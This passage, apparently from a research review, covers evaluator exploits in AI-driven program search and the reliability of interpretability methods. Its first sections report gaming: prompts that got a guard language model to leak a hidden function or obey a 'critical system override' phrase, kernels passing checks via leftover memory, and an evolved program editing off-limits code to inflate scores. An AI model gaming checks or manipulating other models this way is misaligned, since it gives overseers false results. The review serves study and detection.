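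Other weaknesses came from language models inside the evaluator. In one game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to learn its value at a point or to ask a question of a cheap language model that knew the function. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to do so in replies such as "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". The best programs specialised in getting the model to leak the answer quickly. Georgiev and colleagues stopped this by accepting only "yes" or "no" replies, although the cheap model still often answered wrongly.

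In another experiment, the flawed evaluator penalised the right answer. Programs had to win $110 by questioning guards, some of whom lie, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that is logically certain to win, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth. Judged by score alone, these programs look like better solutions, but their questions are in plain English in the code, so a reader can see at once that they manipulate the guards instead of solving the puzzle.

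AlphaEvolve was given a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n*-by-*n* grid, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a grid of side 36 needs 45 tiles. The prompt asked for a program that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, so a program could score well without being general. AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for all the tested sizes, but one such program did inconsistently on other sizes.

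An error in the scoring code can also go unnoticed because the results look reasonable. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) discusses a problem in which the aim is to keep a set of overlaps, positive or negative, as close to zero as possible. AlphaEvolve's code took the largest overlap and then removed its sign, so it ignored large negative values. For overlaps of 3, −5 and 2, the stated problem gives a score of 5 but the code gives 3. AlphaEvolve's reported bound of 1.4557 therefore applies to a different problem. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions separately and give a bound of 1.4688 for the original. Running the evaluator again would have returned 1.4557 every time, so the error shows up only when someone compares the scoring code with the mathematical statement.

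### Fast code that did no work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write **kernels**, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speedups and quotes the company's apology. Sakana AI explained that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

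Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this type in KernelBench, the benchmark the company had used. The evaluator runs the original PyTorch code to get the right answer, which can remain in memory. If a kernel does nothing and its output happens to occupy the same memory, the evaluator reads the right answer there. The kernel passes the test and is very fast because it does no work.

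Seven months after the announcement, Sakana AI's researchers published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. The system therefore did produce faster code, but most of the apparent improvement came from the flawed tasks. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

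Some of the flaws were in the data. Each task used a single input configuration, and in some tasks the output hardly varied across random inputs, so a kernel could skip part of the calculation and still give an acceptable answer. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values, which makes such shortcuts harder to use. It also measures running time in several ways.

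### A cache that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) printed the faulty function in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, which makes this case unusually easy to follow. They were trying to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. A model stores keys and values for every token it has read, and this cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights. They searched for programs that choose which tokens to keep, and scored each one by how well the model then did on a set of long-text tasks.

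When asked to discard 88% of the cache, two of the evolved programs scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, so the researchers became suspicious and checked which tokens the programs had kept. They had kept all of them. The cause was a missing piece at the end of one line:

| Version | Code | Positions returned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]` | The *k* best tokens |
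| Evolved | `np.argpartition(scores, -k)` | All tokens, with the *k* best at the end |

The evaluator did not check how many tokens a program returned, so Poudel and colleagues changed it to reject any program that returns the wrong number. After they restored the missing piece, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 70.6 for the best existing method in their comparison and 84.6 for the method they eventually published.

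The same fault reappeared in a longer search. After 1,073 rounds, the best program scored 90.70 using the same three signals as the published method. By round 1,264, it had been replaced by a program that kept every token and scored 95.61. This time the change was in a part of the file that the researchers had marked as off-limits, but the search software did not enforce the marking. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that one such program can ruin a whole search because high-scoring programs become the parents of later ones, so an inflated score lets the exploit spread through the population.

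Restricting what the search can edit reduces the risk of exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of automated searches for faster computer systems, found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when a language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. One program got around a memory limit by catching the resulting error and continuing to run.

### Learning methods from basic operations

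The same freedom can produce useful results. Real and colleagues started with empty programs and allowed 65 operations, all typically learned by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. They scored each program on its predictions for examples it had not learned from.

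Good programs are extremely rare in this space, perhaps as few as one in a trillion even for a trivial task. The search still produced two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the error. When Real and colleagues then searched on small image-recognition tasks, the best programs outperformed networks of this kind. These programs contained techniques that researchers had already invented, such as averaging the weights over time and normalising the size of each update.

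Other searches started from an existing algorithm and adapted it to the task. When there was little training data, they added steps resembling dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to discourage memorisation. They made the updates shrink over time when the task required fast learning.

These results are unlikely to be artefacts of the scorer, because the improvement held on test images that the search had not used and on other image datasets. The results are surprising mainly because nobody supplied the techniques. Real and colleagues had no particular algorithm in mind, so "unintended" applies only loosely. They could also name the techniques because they already knew them. An equally good but new method would have been harder to recognise in the code.

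AlphaEvolve has produced constructions that are new as well as readable. One problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid where coordinates wrap around at a prime number *p*. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a general recipe that needs

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. It slightly improves on the best previous result. Georgiev and colleagues had asked for programs that work for many values of *p*, which encouraged general recipes. They then used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive proofs and formulas for the sizes of such sets, and checked the formulas against the actual sizes for several primes.

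### Reading the code and rerunning the tests

Suspicion usually began with the results rather than the code. Georgiev and colleagues saw mathematically impossible scores, Poudel and colleagues saw one that was too close to perfect, and outsiders failed to confirm Sakana AI's speedups. Rerunning the original tests would have reproduced the false scores in the first two cases. Reading the code revealed the cause of the cache failure, so the researchers could correct the programs and measure their true performance.

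Comparing code before and after a search also shows how much the search contributed. The program that Poudel and colleagues published has three weights, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The starting program, which drew on earlier research, had weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 and already scored about 91.2. The final search adjusted two weights and added about 0.2 points. The researchers had made a much larger improvement before that by changing the available signals and the starting program after earlier searches stalled.

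Tests held out from the search can reveal that something is wrong without identifying the problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts cases in which a program improves on the tasks visible to the search but not on held-out ones. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. The measure includes both data shortcuts and exploits of the scorer, and it would miss an exploit that worked equally well on the held-out tasks.

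Searches can generate far more code than people can read, so some researchers now automate the reading. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison for 59 problems. For each problem, an automated reviewer read, without running, the fastest kernel listed as correct. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the reviewer rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* builds a similar review into the search. A second AI agent reads each successful program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of new programs. Such reviewers can be wrong. When Lange and colleagues tuned language models to spot ordinary errors in kernels, the models judged 73% to 82% of cases correctly, depending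 on the type of error.

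## How readings are checked and how they have failed

Researchers can determine what code produced by a search does by running it line by line, but they have to test a reading of a neural network less directly. Their tests vary greatly in strength.

| Test | What the researcher does | How a wrong reading can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Looks for a pattern that resembles a sensible method | The network may not depend on the pattern |
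| Decoding | Checks whether the method's intermediate values can be recovered from inside the network | The values may be present but unused |
| Intervention | Removes or replaces internal values and checks the effect on the answers | The intervention may create the effect |
| Predicting failures | Uses the reading to find inputs that the network should get wrong, then tries them | A different method may fail on the same inputs |
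| Estimating accuracy | Calculates from the weights alone how often the network is right | An accurate figure could be luck, unless it holds for many networks |

The order is rough, since a careful ablation can be stronger evidence than a vague prediction. In the dispute over permutation networks, for example, only the more specific interventions could distinguish the two readings.

### Attention patterns that look right

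When a string contains several types of bracket, each closing bracket must match the latest opening bracket that is still open. A programmer would keep the open brackets in a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that concentrated on the last unmatched opening bracket, which made the models appear to use a stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether such heads are typical.

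In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets of two types, nested up to four deep. The models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 40 runs, the average squared difference between two patterns on the same string was 2.20 for models with position labels and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

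Attention can vary this much because the task constrains it little. A closed pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so the network only needs the two brackets' contributions to cancel. Wen and colleagues proved that, for two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, a version of this condition is enough for perfect prediction at any length. Uniform attention, which weights all positions equally, can satisfy it. For example, each opening bracket can add one to a count for its type and depth, and its partner can subtract one. After `([]`, the square brackets have cancelled and one round bracket remains at depth 1, so the next closing bracket must be round. Models with uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy, although their attention patterns contain no trace of the brackets' structure.

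Individual weight matrices can mislead in a similar way. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller one. Two networks pruned this way can compute different functions and still have the same matrix at any chosen position. One matrix is therefore not enough, in general, to identify a network's function, although the proof does not show that training produces such pairs.

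How completely matched brackets cancelled across the whole network was more informative. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models with less complete cancellation were less accurate. Training with a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy at those lengths.

### Values that are present but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with an explicit textbook formula. The network receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, and must return the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*. Position 0 is the last digit. The formula is

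digit = ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For *N* = 300, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the power is 16, the quotient is 18.75, rounding down gives 18, and the remainder on division by 16 is 2.

Three ten-layer transformers, trained from different seeds, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases they had not seen. Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of internal values. At the position of *D*, the probes recovered the power almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient. The final digit became easy to decode in the last layers, at the positions that produce the answer. These results look very much like a network carrying out the formula step by step.

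The probes decoded some of the intermediate values nearly as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. This was an early warning that finding these values in a trained network was not good evidence that it had learned a step that computes them.

In the decisive test, Darade and Thorat changed what the output positions read from the position of *D*. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values at that position with those from a second prompt, the donor, but only for the output positions. If the route carried the quotient, a donor with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer.

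| The donor differed in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* only | 100% | 0% |
| *B* only | 100% | 0% |
| *D* only | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries information to the output positions about which digit to return, but nothing usable about the quotient. Blocking it in the last six layers hardly affected accuracy, while blocking it in all ten reduced accuracy to 32%. A wider search found that information about *N*, *B* and *D* reaches the output positions by mostly separate routes. When only about a fifth of the candidate connections were kept, accuracy was still 93.4%.

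Darade and Thorat's experiments refute the reading that the probes had suggested, in which the network calculates the quotient at the position of *D* and then sends it on. They leave open the possibility that the network uses the formula, because they did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and a quotient could still arise there.

### Interventions that succeed too easily

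Interventions like this one can also test a whole algorithm. For example, if the proposed algorithm first decides whether two inputs are equal, researchers look for the part of the network's internal state that stores this decision. They copy it from one run into another and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's answer would. If the match is good across many swaps, they call the algorithm a **causal abstraction** of the network.

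A single neuron rarely holds the whole decision, so researchers usually train a mapping that separates the decision from everything else in the network's internal state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can produce every possible answer when given suitable values. The mapping can then, in effect, identify the inputs, run the algorithm itself and set internal values that lead to the required answer.

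The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched language models perfectly even when their weights were still random.

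Mappings restricted to linear operations gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained and could do the task. But this restriction makes the test informative only if networks store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do not always. A flexible mapping did not always succeed in practice. On a simpler task, the match for one algorithm stayed at about 50%, probably because the mapping was too small. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but training may not find it.

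Even with a linear mapping, an intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and the network may then reach the expected answer by an abnormal route. To study this problem, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could switch them on.

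Methods that search for an effective intervention easily found these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of one method's successes depended mainly on these pathways when they pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. A common safeguard is to check that the altered state is close to states the network normally enters, but on this task two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the false successes.

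The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, but for that test Liu and Chen deliberately excluded the part of the internal state most likely to carry the real signal. Their check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so the true rate of false successes may be higher.

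### Circuits created by pruning

Pruning a network down to a circuit is also an intervention, because it freezes everything outside the circuit. Drori (2026) replicated the work of Gao and colleagues on weight-sparse transformers and examined whether the pruned circuits still show what the full model does.

Drori first pruned a model for a nonsense task. In sentences where the next word should be "he" or "she", the circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. There was no reason for the full model to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled much of this circuit from parts that normally do something else. The theorem about pruning random transformers suggests that, in a model with enough parts, choosing which ones to remove can create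 a new algorithm.

Pruning also changed what some components did. In the full model, one attention head concentrated on the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining values were large at names and close to zero elsewhere. Another node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

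A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that met Drori's accuracy threshold produced circuits that used only the shortcut. Someone reading one of those circuits would have wrongly concluded that the full model relied on it too.

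These results do not transfer directly to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues held excluded nodes at their average activity, whereas Drori set them to zero. Drori did this because it usually produced smaller circuits, but acknowledges that using the average might have produced more faithful ones. In later discussion, a researcher working on a related method reported similar problems and suggested a stricter test. A faithful circuit should also keep working when experimenters remove random subsets of the excluded nodes, or subsets chosen to make it fail, because removing all of them at once lets the search pick removals whose effects cancel.

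The claim that sparse models are easier to interpret has held up better than the pruning method. Drori usually found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, but the difference was less consistent on one of the three tasks, and the measurement relies on pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) evaluates individual weights across the whole training distribution. An automated system wrote a short description of when each weight matters and tested it on held-out data. It could interpret 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also has support that does not depend on pruning, because the full model made the errors on long lists that the circuit predicted.

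### Predicting errors in the intact network

Correctly predicting which inputs a network will fail on is strong evidence for a reading, because nobody has altered the network and a wrong reading is unlikely to single out those inputs. The prediction has to be specific, since "the model will do worse on long inputs" would fit many different methods. Even precise predictions may not establish how the network works internally, as with Charton's rules for greatest common divisors.

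A good account of a network can also miss the function its designers intended. In 2023, Stephen Casper published a small transformer and challenged others to find both the rule that had labelled its training data and the mechanism the network used. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes an attempt that explained the mechanism but did not find the rule. The solvers argued that the network had never learned the rule, so no one could find it in the weights.

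### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The most demanding test of a reading is whether it accounts for the network's overall accuracy. The proofs that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues derived for permutation networks are one example. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) makes this test a general standard and provides a collection of trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, to try it on.

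The Alignment Research Center holds that explaining why a network performs well means producing a **mechanistic estimate** of its performance, a figure deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand random inputs would also give a figure, but only by assuming that other inputs behave like those thousand, and a mechanistic estimate may not rely on such assumptions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the Center's researchers, extends this restriction to every component inside the network.

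The Center judges an estimate partly by whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than sampling does with the same amount of computation. To judge whether an explanation gives a full understanding of the network, it uses **surprise accounting**. Each fact about the network that the explanation has to check, and that could easily have been otherwise, adds to a total measured in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit. The explanation is complete if the total, including any surprise left in the accuracy itself, is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

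### A network with ten parameters

One of the Center's networks reads two numbers in turn and reports the position of the second-largest, which is just the smaller of the two. It has two neurons, here called *p* and *q*, and ten weights. The Center used its analysis to build a version by hand that is always right. Both neurons start at zero, and each new number *x* updates them from their previous values:

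*p*′ = ReLU(*x* − *p* + *q*), *q*′ = ReLU(−*x* + *p* − *q*).

At the end, the logit for the first position is *p* − *q* and the logit for the second is *q* − *p*. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 5 and 0 after the first step. After the second step, *p* is ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 and *q* is ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. In general, *p* ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and *q* with the amount by which it falls short of the first.

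The trained network came close to this solution. Its second logit minus its first is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the pair of inputs falls into. In four regions, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ, but in a direction that never changes the answer. In the other two, where the inputs can be almost equal, they need to match, and they do to about 1 part in 2,048.

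The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are extremely close. If each pair is plotted as a point on a plane, the failing pairs form two thin wedges that together take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full turn. The calculated error rate is therefore about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it as precisely by sampling would require tens of thousands of runs.

| What the explanation had to check | Bits |
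|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That they match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The Center regards the network as fully understood because it considers 40 bits a plausible figure for the selection that training applied. It did not measure that selection, so the conclusion is less exact than it looks in the table.

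Checking one region at a time soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They think they more or less understand the network.

### A network with 432 parameters

The next network the Center studied closely has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. The roles of five neurons can be read from the weights. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. At each step, neuron 2 holds their total from the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the new number exceeds that total. The table shows the values of all five neurons as the network reads 7,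 9 and 4, with the relevant weights rounded to whole numbers.

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, neuron 2 holds the largest number when the latest input, 4, is left out. Neuron 6 holds the largest number without the 9, and neuron 1 holds the largest without the 7, both with the 4 subtracted. Adding it back gives 7 and 9. These **leave-one-out maxima** are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. Neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the latest input.

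The Center built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time, so the method works. But that network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are too densely connected to read in the same way, and rounding the weights introduces errors that grow as neurons build on one another. The partial reading therefore does not give a good estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

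### Attempts at the challenge

The Center invited others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling, and said success would be a major breakthrough. Two readers soon posted partial explanations. One reported that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 follows a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation, or about 95% on some subsets of inputs, but the reader had not examined most of the other neurons.

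The other, Keane, set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network then made no errors. Its usual mistakes therefore depend on the smaller numbers, which should not affect the answer. Keane describes the combined state of the neurons as moving along a spiral, where its position records how long ago a number arrived. A smaller shift indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. This description may be compatible with the leave-one-out maxima, since it concerns all the neurons together, but nobody has shown how the two fit together.

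Keane found many of these patterns by running the network, and someone replied asking for a version deduced from the weights. Keane responded with formulas that depend on knowing which neurons are active at each step. Neither reader had produced an accuracy estimate that met the challenge.

The Center has since made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the neurons' averages, the correlations between them and more complex statistics. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage shrinks in deeper networks.

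Random networks contain no learned algorithm, so these estimates do not have to account for one. The Alignment Research Center used random networks again in its contest for better methods, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) explains that trained networks remain difficult "even for tiny models", and AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls the problem "remarkably hard". The Center plans to adapt the estimates to each step of training, as structure appears in the weights. The researcher who described the Center's programme admits that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure.

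Even if the plan works, it may not produce readings, meaning accounts that a person can follow. The Center wants an automatic procedure that turns weights into estimates, and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it. Such a procedure could establish that a network is right 95.3% of the time without showing how the network finds the second-largest number.

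## How often training produces a shortcut

The models that Charton trained to compute greatest common divisors and the Pong agents that follow their opponent's paddle show that training can produce shortcuts, but not how often it does. Calculating a rate would require counting all the models that researchers have trained and examined, including those that learned the intended algorithm, and nobody has kept such a count. The best substitute is to train the same model many times and count the runs that produce a shortcut. Studies that do this have found anything from no shortcuts to a shortcut in every run, sometimes on the same task.

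### Which models researchers read

Published cases make unintended algorithms look more common than they are, because surprising results are more likely to be published. Lehman and colleagues chose anecdotes about evolutionary search partly for their surprise. Researchers seldom devote a paper to a network that solves its task in the expected way.

Most of the tasks also have a known answer. Researchers often interpret a network by starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for signs of it, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that for complex tasks the candidates are often unclear. This bias could raise or lower the number of shortcuts found. A known answer makes departures from it easy to notice, which raises the number. But tasks with known answers also tend to have artificial data, which researchers can vary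 at will, and this probably leaves fewer gaps for a shortcut than hospital records do.

Studies that select readable models probably miss shortcuts. Huang and colleagues' decompiler worked almost only on models that generalised. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) left position labels out of the networks in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, mainly because labels prevent generalisation to longer lists, but also because early trials with labels produced algorithms that were harder to interpret. Readable models can also be faulty, however. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with the same recipe, three of which were clearly worse than the rest, and warns that broken models can be "deceptively legible". The study therefore separated good models from bad ones before measuring their readability.

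### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which an easy shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first.

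| Test pairs | Example (the right answer is "no") | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | (mixed answers) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Added preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

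The spread in the middle rows shows that chance can determine how a model treats unfamiliar sentences, even when standard test scores are almost identical. On the passive sentences, however, all 100 copies failed on nearly every pair, so the shortcut, or something with the same effect, appeared every time. Over all the word-overlap pairs that defeat the shortcut, the copies scored between 5% and 55%, and guessing would score 50%. So the shortcut probably affected every copy to some degree, and chance determined how much.

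McCoy and colleagues measured test scores and did not read the weights. The later paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some evidence that the copies split into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that mostly ignores word order. The two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of the space of possible weights where the error is low. One can gradually change a network's weights into those of another network in the same basin while keeping the error low, but not into those of a network in the other group.

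Consistent benchmark scores do not rule out such a split. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty language model training runs and reports that accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size, except in two runs. The BERT copies were also consistent on their standard test.

### Two ways to sort

Gatmiry and colleagues measured how often networks learned different algorithms for the same task. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their starting weights, to sort 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 128 into ascending order. Each network had two attention layers, although one is enough for the task. When the researchers removed the second layer, 74% of the networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the other 26% fell to about zero.

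With both layers in place, all the networks sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly. But the networks that did not need their second layer ("single-stage" networks, in Gatmiry and colleagues' terms) cannot sort consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in scrambled order. At each step, their attention spreads over several numbers slightly larger than the last one written, and later components seem to choose among them. Choosing is harder when the numbers are close together.

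In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles cases where the next number is close, and the second handles larger gaps. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second usually attended to a number between that one and the last number written.

A single-stage network uses a shortcut that works in training because the lists it fails on hardly ever occur there. Of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of 16 numbers, only 113 consist of consecutive numbers, and training used about 246 million lists. The numbers are closer together in longer lists, with an average gap of 7.6 when a list contains 16 of the 128 numbers and 2 when it contains 64. Single-stage networks therefore fail on longer lists, while two-stage networks remain almost perfect.

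The shortcut rate of 74% observed in 100 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%. But this rate depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. Gatmiry and colleagues drew the weights of both layers at a scale of 0.010. With the same task and training data, raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 made every network two-stage, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 made every network single-stage.

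A network that uses only one layer has not necessarily learned a shortcut. In an experiment on finding the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better on long lists, and two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum. The proportion of networks that learned each solution doesn't show how common it is in general, because the researchers chose settings that produced both at similar rates.

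### When two rules fit the data

Other studies make the training data deliberately ambiguous. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type. The researchers also tested them on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

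Most networks applied one rule consistently. One group rejected nearly all the test strings, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have relied on that rule for strings like those in training, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

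Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how small language models turn statements into questions. For "The dogs that do wait can move", the correct question begins with "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A model that always moves the first auxiliary would begin with "do". The training questions fitted both rules, but the researchers varied the share of other training sentences whose structure encourages the main-clause rule. When that share was 10%, some of the 80 runs always moved the first auxiliary, while others followed the main-clause rule on 80% to 100% of test sentences. At 100%, a few runs still moved the first auxiliary.

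*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports a similar result from 50 runs for each mixture of sentences. Every run that stabilised on the test sentences ended at either 0% or 100%, and the mixture changed how likely each outcome was. Experiments like these measure how often training produces each of two rules when researchers have chosen examples that fit both equally well. Ordinary training data may favour one rule much more strongly.

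### Runs that agree

In other experiments, repeated runs mostly produce the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 under 17 learning rules, which differ in how the error signal reaches each weight or how the weights then change. Under four of the rules, the networks memorised the training pairs and got almost all the others wrong. Under the other 13 they grokked, and all used waves of a few frequencies, as in the rotation method. None showed signs of the pizza method that Zhong and colleagues had found in networks with constant attention.

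The circuits differed in size, however. Sager and colleagues measured this with an effective number of neurons,

(Σ*a*ⱼ)² / Σ*a*ⱼ²,

where *a*ⱼ is the size of the outgoing weights of neuron *j*. This equals the total number of neurons if all contribute equally, and 1 if only one contributes. With the standard optimizer, Adam, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were effective. Making the error signals equally large for every neuron raised the number to 254. With seven other optimizers it was between about 120 and 157. Circuit size therefore partly reflects the training procedure, so a large circuit is not necessarily a sign of a complicated algorithm.

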